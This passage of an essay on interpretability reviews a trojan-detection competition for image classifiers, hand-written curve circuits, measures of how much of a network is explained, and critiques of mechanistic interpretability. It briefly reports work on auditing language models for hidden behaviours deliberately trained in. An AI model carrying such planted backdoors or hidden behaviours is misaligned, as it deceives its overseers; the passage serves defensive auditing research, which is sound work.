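| Prototype Generation | Optimises several varied images for a class, with few constraints | 4 | 3 of 4 |

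TextCAVs resembles the concept activation vectors described earlier but needs no example images. Angus Nicolson trained a linear layer to convert CLIP's representation of a word into a direction in the network's activations, then computed the slope of the class score along that direction, as in TCAV. An investigator can therefore quickly test words such as "carrot" or "spoon". For the competition, a language model supplied the word list, and Nicolson ranked the words by how much more strongly the trojaned network responded to them than an ordinary ImageNet network did.

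Both entries that found all four secret trojans compared the trojaned network with a clean one. This works well for planted flaws, but a network that learned a flaw during its original training has no clean version to compare it with. Comparing two networks trained on ImageNet would also miss any flaw that both learned from that dataset.

A fifth entry, which used SNAFUE, found only one of the secret trojans. Its guess for the class "punching bag" was boxing gloves, but the trigger was a potted plant, and its guess for "drum" was a barrel, but the trigger was a carrot. These wrong guesses probably reflected associations the network had learned from ordinary photographs. Prototype Generation had a similar problem, because the usual objective tended to show the strong natural features of a class and obscure the trojan.

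The organisers noted that the benchmark and the competition had together produced several methods that could reveal every patch and natural-feature trojan. But they concluded that helping people diagnose trojans reliably remained hard. A method that works for one trojan may fail on the next, and style trojans were still hard to find.

More recent work of this kind studies language models. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that individual neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had trained into open models. Their method again compares each neuron in the altered model with the same neuron in the original. Neurons used to detect harmful text usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but better than keyword searches.

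### Do planted flaws resemble natural ones?

Trojans may be easier to find than natural flaws because, as Casper's team points out, training tends to produce an unusually strong link between a trigger and its answer. The natural-feature trojans are more realistic because their triggers worked less than half the time and because a network trained on ImageNet does learn to associate forks with food.

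A trojan is also easier to recognise as a flaw once someone has seen it. A fork, for example, clearly isn't good evidence of a cicada. But when a network uses snow to recognise ski resorts, its user has to decide whether this is a mistake or a sensible clue, and synthetic images can't settle that. The competitors also knew that there were exactly four secret trojans, each triggered by an object. An auditor of a real network doesn't have this information, or a list of eight possible answers.

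The benchmark may be realistic in one respect, though. Every tool failed to reveal style trojans, which affect the whole image, much like the hospital colour cast in the tissue-slide tests.

Some of the same tools have found flaws that nobody planted. SNAFUE found that pasting a cat into a photograph of a photocopier can make a classifier label the photocopier a printer. Earlier researchers had found nine such tricks partly by hand. SNAFUE found successful pictures for all nine without human help, and some of them relied on features the earlier work had missed. Each search starts from a chosen pair of classes, such as photocopiers and printers, so these searches are less useful to someone who doesn't know which classes a network might confuse.

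### Writing a circuit by hand

Rebuilding a mechanism from its explanation is a much stricter test of that explanation. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues did this for the curve detectors in block 3b of InceptionV1. The circuit has roughly 50,000 weights, but their explanation takes a few sentences. The first layer detects edges at various angles. The next layers combine these into lines, then into longer lines and slight curves, and finally into full curves. At each stage, a detector has positive weights for smaller pieces that lie along its shape and negative weights for pieces that cut across it. The same pattern of weights repeats, rotated, for each angle.

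The researchers then took a blank network with the same layers and set the weights by hand, following the explanation instead of copying the trained values. The hand-written detectors responded to curves at different angles in much the same way as the originals. Removing the trained detectors from InceptionV1 lowered its performance, and putting the hand-written ones in their place recovered part of the loss.

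An investigator can quantify such a result as in activation patching, by dividing the accuracy that the rebuilt part restores by the accuracy lost when the original was removed. If other channels can do the same job, removing the original lowers accuracy only slightly, and the fraction is a poor measure of how good the copy is.

The explanation of the curve circuit is convincing, but it covers less than 1% of InceptionV1's 6.8 million weights and about ten of the 5,488 channels in its block outputs. Curves are also unusually easy to explain, because one short recipe covers every angle, and nobody has an equally short recipe for a dog's face. Even for curves, the explanation may be incomplete, because Gorton found extra curve detectors in the same layer.

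### Names, predictions and rebuilt computations

There are at least three ways to measure how much of a network someone has explained. One can count the channels that have accurate labels, check how often the explanation predicts the network's behaviour, or ask how much of the computation someone could rebuild from the explanation. These measures can give very different scores for the same network.

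Suppose that a network has three channels, for floppy ears (F), whiskers (W) and a collar (C), each either 0 or 1. It calls an image a dog if

2F − 2W + C − 0.5 > 0

All three labels are accurate, so on the first count the channels are 100% explained. An investigator who knows only the labels might guess that the network looks for floppy ears without whiskers. This rule matches the network on six of the eight possible combinations. It fails when a collar appears alone and when all three features appear together, because the network calls both a dog. Those combinations are rare in photographs, so the rule might be almost perfect on a normal test set.

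But suppose that each channel comes from a 5×5 filter over 32 maps, with 800 weights. Then the investigator has tried to explain only the four numbers in the final formula, less than 0.2% of the 2,404 in total. The labels don't explain how the network tells whiskers from grass, and the investigator couldn't have predicted from them that the network would label a collar on a shop shelf as a dog.

This is roughly the situation in the dispute over Cammarata's essay, where the most quoted figures refer to different networks and different counts:

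| Figure | Network | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 99–100% | An image classifier the size of InceptionV1, retrained with newer components | Last-layer channels that are easy to interpret |
| About 90% | Qwen3-32B, a language model | "Poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron) with one main job |
| Less than 0.01% | The most advanced models | Inner workings that people understand |

All three figures could be correct. The first two are Cammarata's and count interpretable channels or neurons. The third is Jacob Hilton's estimate, reported in *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, and is probably closer to the third kind of count.

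The share of a model's units that researchers can interpret can change a great deal with the tools and the model. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI rated about 1.7% of a language model's neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure. His team now estimates that in Qwen3-32B, 90% of poles have one job, about 7% have two related jobs, and only 2–4% are not yet understood. Some of this change must come from better tools, but the models and the rating methods also differed.

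Cammarata writes that the retrained image classifier is the first non-trivial network he feels he mostly understands, which is a stronger claim than a count of labels. Someone else could test this by planting trojans in that network, including style trojans, and seeing whether his team could find them by reading its channels. Another test would be to rewrite one of its last-layer channels by hand, as he and his colleagues did for the curves.

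The Sokoban network, whose plans researchers could read and edit, is probably the best candidate for a high score on all three counts. But although that network is small, nobody has written out its whole computation by hand.

### Expert time and automated research

Explanations have taken a lot of work to produce. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) cites a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. After months of intensive work, DeepMind researchers found a group of components that seemed to be involved in one task. When the format of the task changed slightly, those components explained the model's performance less well.

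Just naming channels by hand takes a long time. If an expert needed an hour to label and test each of InceptionV1's 5,488 block outputs, the job would take almost three years of full-time work and produce only the first kind of count.

AI agents have made this part of the work much easier. Cammarata's team uses them to run large numbers of experiments on channels and circuits. Tigges and colleagues had agents describe neurons in a language model, then tested the descriptions in several ways, such as checking whether each one predicts when its neuron will activate.

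Naming every neuron still wouldn't make any particular answer easy to explain. On one language model, the same team kept only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's selected components for each word fragment, and the model's loss rose by just 2.9%. This is a large simplification, but an explanation would still have to cover 320 neurons per layer. inneratom-ai applied the same limit on loss to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed to stay within it fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number grew about twentyfold.

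Automation also makes it more important to check that the judge is reliable. If Casper's team had relied on CLIP to judge their tools, they would have picked one that was useless to people. Newer models are much better at interpreting images, but it is still worth comparing an automated judge with human participants or known planted flaws before using it on thousands of channels.

### The case against the whole project

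Hendrycks and Hiscott think that trying to explain networks part by part is misguided and deserves fewer resources. They compare a network to the weather, which meteorologists forecast without tracing individual molecules. They doubt that anyone could compress the behaviour of a leading model, whose weights fill terabytes, into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. If someone could, they argue, the model itself could probably be far smaller. Any short explanation would also leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

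Hendrycks and Hiscott add that the field's record is poor. Feature visualizations of channels were often hard to interpret unless researchers picked the best ones. In a 2020 study, the heatmaps from one popular type of attribution method barely changed when researchers replaced some of the network's layers with random values. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer a "top-down" approach, which looks for patterns across many neurons and uses them to control the model.

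The argument about compression is weaker than it looks, because one person doesn't have to remember a whole explanation. Nobody remembers every line of a large program, but engineers can look up the part they need. Tens of thousands of weights can also sometimes have a short description, as in the curve circuit. The point about unusual cases is more serious. A tidy explanation would miss inputs like a collar on a shop shelf, and an explanation that is right for 96% of images may be wrong about the ones that matter most.

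Hendrycks and Hiscott also point out that models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers, and infer that individual components reveal little. But in a network with residual connections, information can bypass a missing layer, so the network's behavior can stay much the same even if the layer's components have clear functions.

One of the two readers who commented on the article objected that the top-down approach also makes strong assumptions, because it treats concepts as fixed directions that mean the same thing everywhere in the activation space. The maze-solving network partly supports this objection, since a cheese vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was in nearly the same place.

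The other reader had studied a small language model fine-tuned on the *Meditations* of Marcus Aurelius. Of 15 features that the fine-tuning had added to one layer, 13 had almost no effect when removed, as Hendrycks and Hiscott would expect. But when the reader grouped features that tended to be active together, three of the five groups had two to seven times the effect of the best single feature. The reader concluded that bottom-up and top-down methods are less distinct than the article suggests. This is an informal report on one model, but CODEC's results on a ResNet-50 also showed that groups of channels can be more useful than single ones.

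Some researchers have responded by changing their goals. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith and other members of Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that they had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. They now choose specific problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measure their progress on those. An explanation of a small part of a network can then be useful if it helps solve the problem better than a simpler method does.

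The newer work on neurons has revived the more ambitious goal but has not yet answered the objection about unusual cases. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praises that work but recalls that researchers originally hoped to explain and even anticipate harmful behaviour, including in situations unlike the training data. A description that predicts a neuron's activity on ordinary text may not do this. Planted flaws are a more relevant test because their triggers are missing from the data most tools examine. So far, even the tools that work best on them fail on whole classes of trigger.
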